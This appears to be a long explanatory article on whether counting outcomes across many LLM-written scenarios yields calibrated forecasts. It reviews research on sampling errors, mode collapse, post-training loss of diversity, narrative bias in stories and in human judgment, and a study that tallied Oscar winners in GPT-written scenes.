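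Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each. Ten models passed none of the statistical tests. With samples this large, such tests reject even small errors, so the sizes of the errors are more informative. For an event with a 70% chance, eight models were off by 0.27 to 0.32, which is about the error a model would make by giving the likelier outcome every time. One model was off by only 0.02.

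On *UnpredictaBench*, reasoning before answering raised the pass rates of four models by only 0 to 3.5 percentage points. One of them, Qwen3.5 35B, produced many values while reasoning but then usually reported the same one. With 20 samples per problem, the numbers in its reasoning passed 47% of the tests, while its final answers passed 17%.

Gu, De and colleagues told Gemini models to guard one of four servers, choosing each equally often so that an attacker could not predict the choice. Over 1,024 separate calls, three recent versions guarded at least one server so rarely that an attacker who knew how often they guarded each would succeed 97% to 99.9% of the time. Guarding each server equally often would have limited the attacker to 75%. When the researchers put a random number in the prompt, though, all but the smallest Qwen3 models could use it to choose among digits with equal probability.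 Supplying random numbers would not fix scenario counting, because a model that uses such a number to choose an ending must first decide the odds of that ending, and the count would then only reproduce a stated probability.

The models in these studies are no longer the strongest available. GPT-5.4's results suggest that newer models may sample better, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed fewer than 5% of the problems from Abaskohi and colleagues, so progress has been uneven.

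### When the model has to supply the odds

A reasonable objection to all of these tests is that a model's failure to follow odds in a prompt might be weak evidence of how it expresses its own uncertainty. Someone who asks once for an outcome with 70/30 odds may be well served by the more likely one, and the model has no information about the 199 other chats under way.

Jang and colleagues' survey test is closer to forecasting in that the prompt did not contain the odds. They took 100 questions with five possible answers from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different Americans, described in the prompts by traits such as age, race, income and party. The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. When they instead asked the model once per question how Americans' answers were distributed, the distance was 0.22.

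In a smaller test with 50 calls per simulated person, 57% of person-question pairs got the same answer every time. A real person would also tend to repeat an answer, so the problem is not the repetition itself but how far the pooled answers were from the public's. Choosing simulated people who matched the actual respondents didn't help. Sampling also did worse on the 25 questions where the model's own description was least accurate, with a distance of 0.49 compared with 0.34.

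The researchers reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 by changing the order of the answers, the wording of the question and the position of the person's description in the prompt. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening phrases had almost no effect. When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, almost any added variety will reduce the distance, so they also checked which way the answers shifted. For Qwen3 8B, the distance between the pooled answers and the model's own description of public opinion fell from 0.51 to 0.29, which suggests that the new variety reflected something the model had learned.

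The variety among the scenarios may come from the person who wrote the prompts. If each of 36 prompts produces the same ending every time it is run, the count for an ending measures how many of the prompts lead to it, and a different set of 36 could give a different forecast.

### What this would do to a forecast

Suppose a model believes that British growth has a 70% chance of beating 0.6%, and the belief is correct. If its scenarios are faithful draws from that belief, a very large set gives a forecast of 70% and an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the model always writes the likelier outcome, the forecast is 100%, which scores 0 if growth beats 0.6% and 1 if it doesn't. The expected score is then 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50%.

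| Correct belief | Expected score if the count matches it | Expected score if the model always writes the likelier outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.248 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

The loss is largest when the true chance is near 50% and shrinks to almost nothing near 0% or 100%. If the true chances in a set of questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average score rises from 0.167 to 0.25, which is no better than if the model had answered 50% to every question. The logarithmic score would penalize such forecasts much more heavily.

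Generating more scenarios wouldn't help, and the forecaster might take 200 identical endings as a sign of great confidence. Nobody could correct the forecasts afterwards from the counts alone, because beliefs of 55% and 95% would both produce 100%. A milder distortion would be less harmful. If the model squared the odds, a belief of 70% would come out as 84%, for an expected score of 0.23, and the counts would still separate likely events from very likely ones.

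### Whether longer texts vary more

The strongest reason to doubt that these results apply to scenarios is that a one-word answer depends on one or two random draws, while an 800-word story depends on about a thousand. GPT-4o's preference for A over B doesn't show that it would describe the same events if it wrote about the same summer 200 times, because a strike or a fall in oil prices might enter a story early by chance and change how it ends.

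Longer texts vary in wording. Researchers measure this with the branching factor, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) applied it to tasks that included writing news and stories. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that post-training typically divides the branching factor by two to five, and can lower it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a text. But even 1.2 choices per token would leave about 80 million equally likely texts after 100 tokens. Two hundred scenarios will therefore almost never repeat word for word, though they could all still end with strong growth.

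Small distortions can also add up over a long text. Suppose growth beats 0.6% unless at least one of four setbacks occurs, and the model gives each setback an independent 10% chance. Growth then has a $0.9^4$, or 66%, chance of beating 0.6%. If the model writes each setback into only 2% of its stories, the stories will still vary, but growth will beat 0.6% in 92% of them.

Zhao and colleagues found errors of this kind in longer outputs. They asked six models to write image-generator prompts, each describing a person in a coat, and specified how often each characteristic should occur. GPT-4o made 75% of its people male when the target was 49.5%, and Llama 4 Scout made 97% of its people female. Llama 3.3 gave 96% of its people green coats, although all seven colours were supposed to be equally common. The models also wrote medical exam questions, with instructions to place the correct answer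 at random among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 55% of the questions and at A in under 5%. Most of these results are less extreme than 200 identical answers, which gives the objection some support, but the shares were still far from their targets. The texts were much shorter than a scenario, and the models again had to follow odds given in the prompt.

The best evidence that sampled text can reflect a model's uncertainty comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled repeated answers to factual and mathematical questions at temperature 1, grouped the answers by meaning, and compared the most common answer's share of the samples with how often that answer was correct. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base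 models that reasoned step by step before answering.

Their explanation is that training to predict text removes errors that are easy to correct. If a base model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by lowering that share. But it can make this correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. That is plausible for a one-sentence answer about a capital city, but much less so when the model reaches the answer through a page of reasoning.

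A scenario resembles the page of reasoning more than the sentence, because its ending depends on events that the model hasn't yet written. If the explanation is right, length could make scenarios more varied but also remove the reason to expect each outcome to appear in the right share of them. The comparison is imperfect, since step-by-step reasoning is meant to find a correct answer and a story isn't, but it suggests that a base model's short answers are more likely to reflect its beliefs than a chatbot's long stories are.

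None of these studies tested full scenarios, though such a test would be easy to run. A researcher could have a model write 200 stories in which someone draws a marble from a bag of 70 red and 30 blue ones, and count the red draws. If the marble was red in about 140 stories, the results for one-word answers would be much weaker evidence against scenario counting. If it was red in all 200, writing a full story instead of one word would not have helped. A harder version would use real questions about the future and compare the share of stories in which each event happens with the probability the model states.

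## Why generated scenarios resemble one another

Even a perfect forecaster's scenarios would resemble one another. If British growth over the summer has a 90% chance of beating 0.6%, it should do so in about nine in ten scenarios, and nearly all of them should mention the Bank of England. Similarity is a fault only when scenarios match more often than draws from the right distribution would. Researchers call this mode collapse, and they call too much variety over-dispersion.

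### The collision ratio

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure both faults with one number. They take the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, or "collide", and divide it by the same chance under the target distribution:

$$R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}, \qquad C(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)^2.$$

Here $p$ is the target distribution, $q$ is the model's, and the sum runs over the possible answers $a$. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion.

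If strong growth has a true chance of 70%, two scenarios drawn from the right distribution agree about growth with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

| Share of the model's scenarios with strong growth | Chance that two scenarios agree | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

A model that reverses the odds, with strong growth in only 30% of its scenarios, still gets a perfect ratio, because the ratio measures how varied the answers are, not whether the right answers are the common ones.

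Long texts almost never match word for word, so Skobelev and colleagues use a similarity score between 0 and 1 instead of exact matches. The table uses the score that matters for a forecast, which is 1 if two scenarios get the same mark and 0 if they don't.

It might seem that imperfect training would always make a model too repetitive, but Skobelev and colleagues show that the error can go either way. If $b$ is the average error in each probability over many training runs, then

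$$E[C(q)] = C(p) + \text{variance between runs} + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p\cdot b.$$

If two training runs on different samples of data produce models with strong growth in 90% and 50% of their scenarios, the average is the correct 70%. But their collision chances are 0.82 and 0.50, which average 0.66, above the true 0.58, so variation between runs causes some collapse even without systematic error. If every run instead produces 50%, the squared error adds 0.08, but the last term subtracts 0.16 because the error takes probability away from the likelier outcome. The total falls to 0.50, and the scenarios are over-dispersed. Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on an artificial language whose true probabilities they knew. The models with the least data were over-dispersed, while most of the others had collapsed.

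### How training concentrates probability

One proposed cause is typicality bias, a preference for familiar text among the people who rate a model's answers during post-training. A 2025 paper by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, as summarised by Skobelev and colleagues, found that raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore attributes the resulting loss of variety to the data as well as the algorithm.

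The bias gets into the model in a few steps. Developers turn the ratings into a reward $r(y)$ for each possible text $y$. Training then raises the probability of texts with high rewards, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ discourages the model from moving far from its original distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible result of such training is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

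If the raters' preference for typical text adds $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the reward, the first factor becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$, training squares the probability of every text and rescales the results. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this effect, because the raters do have this preference.

This sharpening can distort forecasts because it applies to individual texts rather than outcomes. Suppose a base model gives 40% to one familiar story of steady growth and 10% to each of six stories in which different setbacks hold growth back. Weak growth then has a 60% chance. Squaring each story's probability gives the familiar story a weight of 0.16 and the six setback stories a combined weight of 0.06, so the chance of weak growth falls to 27% merely because it can happen in more ways.

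Rewards can narrow the output even if the raters have no such bias. Without a penalty, a model gets the most reward by always producing the highest-reward text. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only counteracts it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that outcomes end up appearing in proportion to their rewards. Counting those outcomes would give calibrated forecasts only if the rewards were proportional to the real probabilities.

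*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents collapse, because the formula for $\pi^*$ never gives zero probability to a text the original model could produce. That is true of the formula, but a probability above zero can still be too small for a future to appear among 200 scenarios. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Time-R1*, trained a small model to predict the dates of news events and set $\beta$ at 0.001. At that setting, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a text's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, if training reaches the optimum. A future with a 30% chance would then turn up about once in 51,000 stories if the alternative had that advantage. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, but Skobelev and colleagues also cite a proof by GX-Chen and colleagues that common combinations of reward and penalty have concentrated optima.

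*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of this similarity in the probabilities of single tokens. Across 14 models, the researchers found that many sensible continuations rank below nonsensical ones. Software often samples only from the top-ranked tokens, and any such cutoff either excludes sensible options or includes nonsensical ones. To estimate how much variety this loses, the researchers restricted the first two tokens of each reply to ones that a judge model had rated sensible, then sampled as usual. Variety of meaning was 0.40 on their scale, compared with 0.25 without any filter and 0.33 with the best ordinary cutoff.

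They also found that probability drops too steeply from one rank to the next, even among equally good options. GPT-5.5, for example, repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when someone asks for a random city. If two tokens would continue a text equally well, but each token is a tenth as likely as the one ranked above it, the first gets 90%, the second gets 9%, and nonsense gets the remaining 1%. Raising the temperature would increase the probability of both the second token and the nonsense.

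The loss of variety compounds with each choice. After ten such choices, 39% of the sensible texts will contain the top option every time, compared with about 0.1% if both options were equally likely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that for distributions of this shape, nearly eliminating nonsense removes about half the possible variety, or more, at each choice.

Their measure treats all sensible answers as equally desirable, which suits picking random cities but not forecasting. If one future has a 90% chance, a model that wrote every plausible future equally often would spread its scenarios far too widely. The compounding still matters for scenarios because a long story contains many choices, but only choices that affect the outcome can change the count.

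### Where in post-training the variety goes

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three lines of models trained from the same base model, Olmo 3 7B. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 kinds of task, including summaries, stories, code and contested questions, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Line | Training on example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
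|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines go through the same kinds of training but lose the base model's variety at different stages, which suggests that the loss depends on the training data as well as the method. The Think line's example answers came from only two other models. The Instruct line started from the Think model after its first stage, was then trained on answers from a wider range of sources, and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety.

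Turning off the Think models' reasoning did not restore the variety, so reasoning before answering does not fully explain the narrowing. Some of the loss is harmless because post-training also removes wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. Losing impossible futures would help a forecaster, but nobody can check a scenario about next summer the way they can check a program.

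Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety most. According to Karouzos and colleagues, earlier work on stories found the steepest drop in variety during preference training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that answers to 100 open-ended questions were already very similar after training on example answers, in both the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 families, and that later stages added little. In Jang and colleagues' one-word tests, by contrast, OLMo 2 moved further from its targets at every stage. The prompts may explain part of the disagreement, since Fortier and colleagues chose questions already known to produce similar answers. Using a larger model won't necessarily help either, because *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* cites research in which larger models were less varied than smaller ones.

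Fortier and colleagues also argue that post-training mostly reveals habits the base model already has. They gave base models the start of a sentence that compares time to something. With a plain opening, the comparisons were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of its sentences. A forecaster who wants more varied scenarios from a base model should therefore have it continue something like a news report and avoid an opening that sounds like a chatbot.

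In another test, the fine-tuning data included one example of a strange metaphor, such as time as a sandwich. The model did not learn it and still compared time to a river in 48% of cases. It took five to seven copies of the example for the model to learn the strange metaphor. This shows that habits are easier to strengthen than to create, but post-training may still create them. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a study that traced one model's recurring tales of Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

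### What mixing models can add

Pooling scenarios from several models may cancel out tendencies specific to each model, but it works less well for tendencies the models share. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes repetition within one model from similarity across different developers' models, and reports evidence of both.

The best-known work on the second problem is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). Its main example is a request for a metaphor about time, and it describes the models' answers as falling into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that example with several methods in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, and none of them supported the description. They also object that the original work compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Any two stories about the British economy, for example,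 will look similar when the comparison is with a recipe. Much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Some remained under a stricter comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

This objection doesn't apply to Fortier and colleagues' counts, because they counted what each metaphor compares its subject to. With the chatbot-like opening, metaphors from the three base models they tested agreed for some subjects but not for others.

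| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |

If the models' outputs were pooled, "shadow" would still be the most common choice for doubt. For time, an equal mix would give at least 54% thieves and 29% rivers, which looks more varied than any one model's output, but adding a second model with outputs like Llama's would make rivers more common than thieves. A count over pooled scenarios would likewise depend on which models the forecaster chose, as a count over several prompts depends on the prompts.

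It's unclear how far metaphors resemble forecasts in this respect. *IDEAFix* (2026) studied requests for inventive solutions and found that ideas from different models stayed similar and leaned heavily toward digital technology, even when the prompts made individual ideas more novel. A shared tendency like this would be harder to notice in scenarios than a repeated metaphor, and averaging across models would not remove it.

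### Varied stories with the same ending

Most of this research measures variety in words or meanings, but a count depends on neither. Stories with different wording can all end in strong growth. Two stories that differ only in their growth figures, 0.7% in one and 0.5% in the other, would be counted as opposite outcomes.

Varied wording is an especially poor guide to how much scenarios differ. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's stories scored higher than its base model's on variety of wording (0.80 against 0.23) but lower on variety of meaning (0.20 against 0.54). The measure of meaning can also mislead, because pairs of the Think model's stories still contradicted each other on balance in a separate test for logical conflict, even though they were much more alike in meaning than the base model's. Scenarios that look repetitive might therefore still give conflicting outcomes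 for growth.

Varying the names in generated stories can do little to make the stories less alike. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories and found that characters called Elara and Elias kept reappearing. At first, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time. The researchers then had each model write its story with blanks for the names and propose several sets of names, and a program rejected those that were already common. This cut the figure to 0.4%. But the stories as a whole became only slightly less similar, and the researchers say this small change doesn't show that the plots were more varied. They also cite an earlier finding that human writing has seven to nine times as much plot variety as model output. Plot is closer than names to what a forecaster counts, though different plots can still lead to the same growth figure.

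Banning a model's 20 most common names mostly led it to repeat other names instead. Gemma 3 27B used "Hemlock" 44 times, and Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before, used "Zorvath" 78 times. A forecaster who forbids a model's most common ending might likewise just get another ending repeatedly.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) defines variety by outcomes. Its software, which does not use a language model, searches through chains of possible events and treats two scenarios as different only if they end differently on the questions an analyst cares about. Starting from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, it produced eight scenarios. Three wars broke out among those countries over the next five years, and each appeared at the end of one of the scenarios. Forecasting by counting requires each outcome to appear in proportion to its probability.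 Because the software writes one scenario per outcome, the share of scenarios with a given outcome is not its probability, which is also true of scenario planning by hand.

Very few studies have measured the variety of generated scenarios about the real future, and the two that come closest did not count outcomes. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) asked models for scenarios about ecology in Europe in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and compared them with scenarios written by people. GPT-3.5's scenarios used a small vocabulary and were often incomplete. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human scenarios was more varied, and experts could not tell machine-written scenarios from human ones. But the study measured variety by counting unique words, and all these models are long out of date.

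In *Time-R1*, the model wrote news items for future months on eight themes, three items per request. Liu and colleagues then kept the five most dissimilar items per theme and month, which left 40 a month, and scored each by its similarity to the closest real news story from that month. This tests whether the items are plausible but cannot test whether their frequencies are right, because the filter removes the repetition that a count would use. If 60 of 100 items had described a rate cut, the filter might have kept only one.

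### Whether collapse is inevitable

The best evidence that models can recover the right amount of variety comes from Skobelev and colleagues, who fine-tuned four small chat models on human data. In one experiment, the models answered questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups, and the target was how real members had answered. In another, the models wrote programs, and the target was how much people's correct solutions varied in structure.

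| Model | Surveys, before | Surveys, after | Code, before | Code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05 to 2.42 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 to 2.92 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 to 1.10 | 0.99 to 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 to 2.02 | 1.00 to 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The numbers are median collision ratios. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 4B was too repetitive on surveys and too varied on code, so neither fault is a fixed property of a model. The code ratio counts only valid Python, which made up just 13.5% of the model's outputs on that task before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a small amount of data could move a model further from the right variety. Qwen3.5 2B's ratio on one survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 early in fine-tuning. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the right variety on all three surveys.

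A model could produce the right variety of answers and still be inaccurate. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 2B had almost perfect ratios on the surveys, but its typical distance from the real answers was at least 0.32 on every survey. An error of 0.32 is what you would get by always answering "yes" when the chance is 68%. Fine-tuning reduced the typical distance to between 0.06 and 0.11 across all models and surveys, which is the more useful result for anyone who wants to count answers.

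Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model close enough to its target must have nearly the right variety:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The quantity under the root, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse the model predicts text from the target than an ideal predictor would. It adds up over a text, and the bound is informative only when the total is below 1. For a scenario of 1,000 tokens, the average divergence per token would have to be below 0.001. Skobelev and colleagues concede that the bound gives no useful guarantee even for their programs, so the case for longer texts depends on the experiments.

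A forecaster would also struggle to find the right data. The survey models trained on other people's answers to the same questions used to test them, and each question had many respondents. A forecasting question, such as how the British economy will perform in the second quarter of 2026, has only one outcome. To learn how varied its scenarios should be, a model would have to train on many past questions with one outcome each, and what it learned would have to apply to new ones. Some transfer is possible, since Skobelev and colleagues mention a study in which fine-tuning on 1,000 survey records made a model's answers to other surveys more realistic.

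*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can also increase the variety of long stories without making them worse. The researchers paired each prompt with several different good answers and added random noise to the model's input, so the model learned to write different stories under different noise. On one set of story prompts, Qwen2.5 7B's score for variety of meaning rose from 30 to 41 out of 100, and its quality score rose from 36 to 51. But the researchers chose training answers to cover as many kinds of story as possible, regardless of how common each kind should be. A scenario writer trained this way could produce unlikely futures far too often.

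## How a plausible story differs from a probable event

A varied set of scenarios can still give the wrong odds, because language models learn from what people write, and people write to interest and persuade readers. For example, many readers would find "a dock strike will hold up British exports in May and growth will be weak" more convincing than "British growth will be weak", because it supplies a cause. But if a strike has a 5% chance of happening and would lead to weak growth 60% of the time, the longer prediction has only a 3% chance of coming true, while the shorter one might have a 30% chance.

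The conjunction fallacy is the error of rating the more detailed of two predictions as more likely, as in the early-election example. A forecaster can easily commit it when judging how likely a single persuasive scenario is. Counting removes that judgment, since a gripping scenario and a dull one each add 1/200 to the total. But counting doesn't affect which scenarios the model writes.

### Why improbable scenarios can still give good odds

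A common objection to detailed scenarios is that each of them is almost certain to be wrong. No real summer will match any of the 200 stories in every particular. That is true, but it doesn't matter for a count, because the probability of an event $A$ is the sum over all the stories that contain it:

$$P(A) = \sum_{s\,:\,A \text{ happens in } s} P(s).$$

Suppose each story specifies ten independent details, such as whether there is a strike, and each detail has two equally likely outcomes. There are then 1,024 possible stories, each with a probability of less than 0.1%. If growth beats 0.6% in 307 of them, the probability that growth beats 0.6% is 307/1,024, or about 30%. Adding ten more such details makes each story about a thousand times less likely, but there are also about a thousand times as many stories, so the probability that growth beats 0.6% stays the same. Similarly, every respondent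 to an opinion poll is unique, yet a sample of them can show how a country will vote.

The objection does apply to someone who picks one scenario and plans as if it will happen. It also applies when the event being forecast consists of many things that must all happen.

### How the choice of story could shift the odds

A weaker objection survives, which is that the model may write some futures too often because they make better stories. Imagine a writer who thinks of futures at their true odds but is $w$ times as likely to write one down if a certain event happens in it. An event with probability $p$ then appears in a share

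$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

of the finished stories.

| True chance | Share of stories if $w = 3$ | Share of stories if $w = 1/3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 25% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 56% | 13% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |

When the true chance is 30%, a $w$ of 3 worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.28.

Drama is one reason to expect $w$ to differ from 1. Kitzmann and Mistele, in *The Availability Heuristic*, describe a survey in which 80% of people thought accidents killed more people than strokes, although strokes killed twice as many. People also thought tornadoes killed more often than asthma, which caused 20 times as many deaths. Kahneman attributes these errors to the media, which cover unusual deaths more than ordinary ones because the public wants to read about them. A language model learns from the same coverage, but it could learn that newspapers report tornadoes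 more than asthma without predicting that tornadoes will kill more people, so the survey shows only a possible source of error.

Causes also tend to lead to their expected effects more reliably in stories than in the world. If a writer mentions a dock strike in May, readers expect it to matter by August. Suppose that in reality a strike raises the chance of weak growth from 30% to 40%, but in stories that mention a strike, growth is weak 90% of the time. If a fifth of the stories mention one, weak growth will appear in 42% of the whole set, when it should appear in 32%. Strikes could be as common in the stories as in reality, so checking how often each cause occurs would not reveal the error.

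Endings could cause a similar problem. A story that opens with trade talks in June usually ends with their outcome, whereas real talks often drag on past a forecaster's deadline. Many forecasting questions are about whether something will happen by a deadline, and the answer is usually no. If a language model tends to resolve its stories, too many of those events would happen on time in the futures it writes.

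### What imagining an outcome does to people's forecasts

Imagining an event can make people think it more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine one of two outcomes before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, which made no further difference.

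Other studies have found the same pattern with explanations. In a 1977 experiment, people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later do something, such as commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but they rated it more likely than did people who hadn't explained it. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such studies, argues that people temporarily assume the outcome is true and ask how well it fits the evidence, but neglect to ask how well the alternatives fit.

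How easily people can imagine a very unlikely event can also affect how they judge it. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors gave more weight to a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match.

Considering more than one outcome seems to remove the effect. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, gave students information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the information showed no link between taking risks and success. Some students then explained why one possibility might be true, either that risk-taking helps, that it hurts or that it makes no difference. Others explained two of these possibilities, one after the other. All the students, including a control group that explained nothing, then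 gave their own view on a scale from 1 (risk-taking hurts) to 13 (it helps), with 7 meaning no relationship, and estimated the correlation.

| What the students explained | Average rating | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.24 | 0.32 |
| Why risk-taking hurts | 5.87 | −0.17 |
| Why it makes no difference | 8.10 | 0.29 |
| Why it helps | 10.12 | 0.65 |
| Any two of these | 8.24 to 8.93 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

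Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining a second possibility prompts people to imagine further alternatives. This depends on the second outcome being plausible. When students gave reasons for their ratings, those who had explained two possibilities were as likely to mention the third as the ones they had explained. The results from the 307 students also rule out two simpler explanations. If students had averaged the two possibilities, those who explained "hurts" and "no difference" would have given lower ratings than those who explained "helps" and "no difference", but the ratings were about the same. If they had merely been confused, their ratings would have been close to 7 and their confidence lower, and neither happened.

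However, the second explanation only returned the students to the control group's view, which also overestimated the relationship, since the firefighters' answers showed none. The students probably started out believing that firefighters need to take risks. Imagining several outcomes removed the bias from imagining just one, but it didn't correct that belief.

Asking people for more examples can weaken their belief in what the examples support. In an experiment that Kitzmann and Mistele describe, people who recalled twelve occasions on which they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. The first group seem to have judged by how hard the occasions were to recall rather than by how many they found.

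In scenario counting, these experiments are less relevant to the model, which writes each scenario in a fresh chat, than to the people who read the scenarios. A forecaster who reads a vivid story about a recession may come to expect one, so anyone who plans to compare the count with their own judgment should write that judgment down before reading the scenarios. The findings may also apply to a model that writes one story and then states a probability in the same reply.

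### Counting Oscar winners in stories

*Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) reports the storytelling test closest to scenario counting. In April and May 2023, Pham and Cunningham had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scenes in which a family watches the 2022 Academy Awards. The prompt listed the nominees and told the model to end with the presenter announcing the winner. Both models' training data ended in September 2021, six months before the ceremony. Two research assistants ran each prompt 50 times, on separate accounts, and counted how often each nominee won. They also asked the models directly which nominee was most likely to win.

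| Award | Actual winner | GPT-4 stories | GPT-4 asked directly | GPT-3.5 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor | Troy Kotsur | 100% | 25% | 2% |
| Actor | Will Smith | 97% | 19% | 80% |
| Supporting actress | Ariana DeBose | 99% | 35% | 73% |
| Actress | Jessica Chastain | 42% | 13% | 0% |
| Picture | *CODA* | 18% | 2% | 0% |

On average, 71% of GPT-4's stories gave the award to the actual winner, whereas picking nominees at random would be right 18% of the time. Pham and Cunningham conclude that asking for stories brings out an ability to forecast that direct questions do not.

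Much of the gap comes from direct answers that named nobody or several people. For best actor, GPT-4 declined to pick anyone in 48% of its direct answers and gave several names in another 26%. Smith got 19% of all direct answers but 73% (19 of 26) of those that named one person, which is much closer to his 97% in stories. But for best actress, Chastain got only about 22% of the direct answers that named one person, so the stories did better even after this adjustment.

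GPT-4 might have seen the results in its training data. Pham and Cunningham checked for this by asking about things that nobody could have predicted in September 2021, including winning lottery numbers and the last four teams in the 2022 college basketball tournament. Both models failed every time. But the Oscars were much more widely discussed than lottery numbers, so this check could have missed a stray mention of the awards in later training data.

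They also repeated the experiment in May 2024, when GPT-4's training data included the awards. Chastain's share of the stories rose from 42% to 100%, and *CODA*'s from under a fifth to 100%. The 2023 version therefore probably hadn't learned those two results. The comparison is less informative about Kotsur, Smith and DeBose, whose shares were already too close to 100% to rise much.

In the second experiment, GPT-3.5's data ended in January 2022, before the ceremony, yet Smith won in all of its stories. This is somewhat reassuring about the Smith result because it shows that an outcome can appear in every story without the model having seen it happen, as the tests of repeated short answers would suggest.

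The repeat also weakens the comparison between the two prompts, because it shows that the direct prompt is a poor benchmark for forecasting. When asked directly in 2024, GPT-4 named *CODA* only 2% of the time, even though its training data contained the answer.

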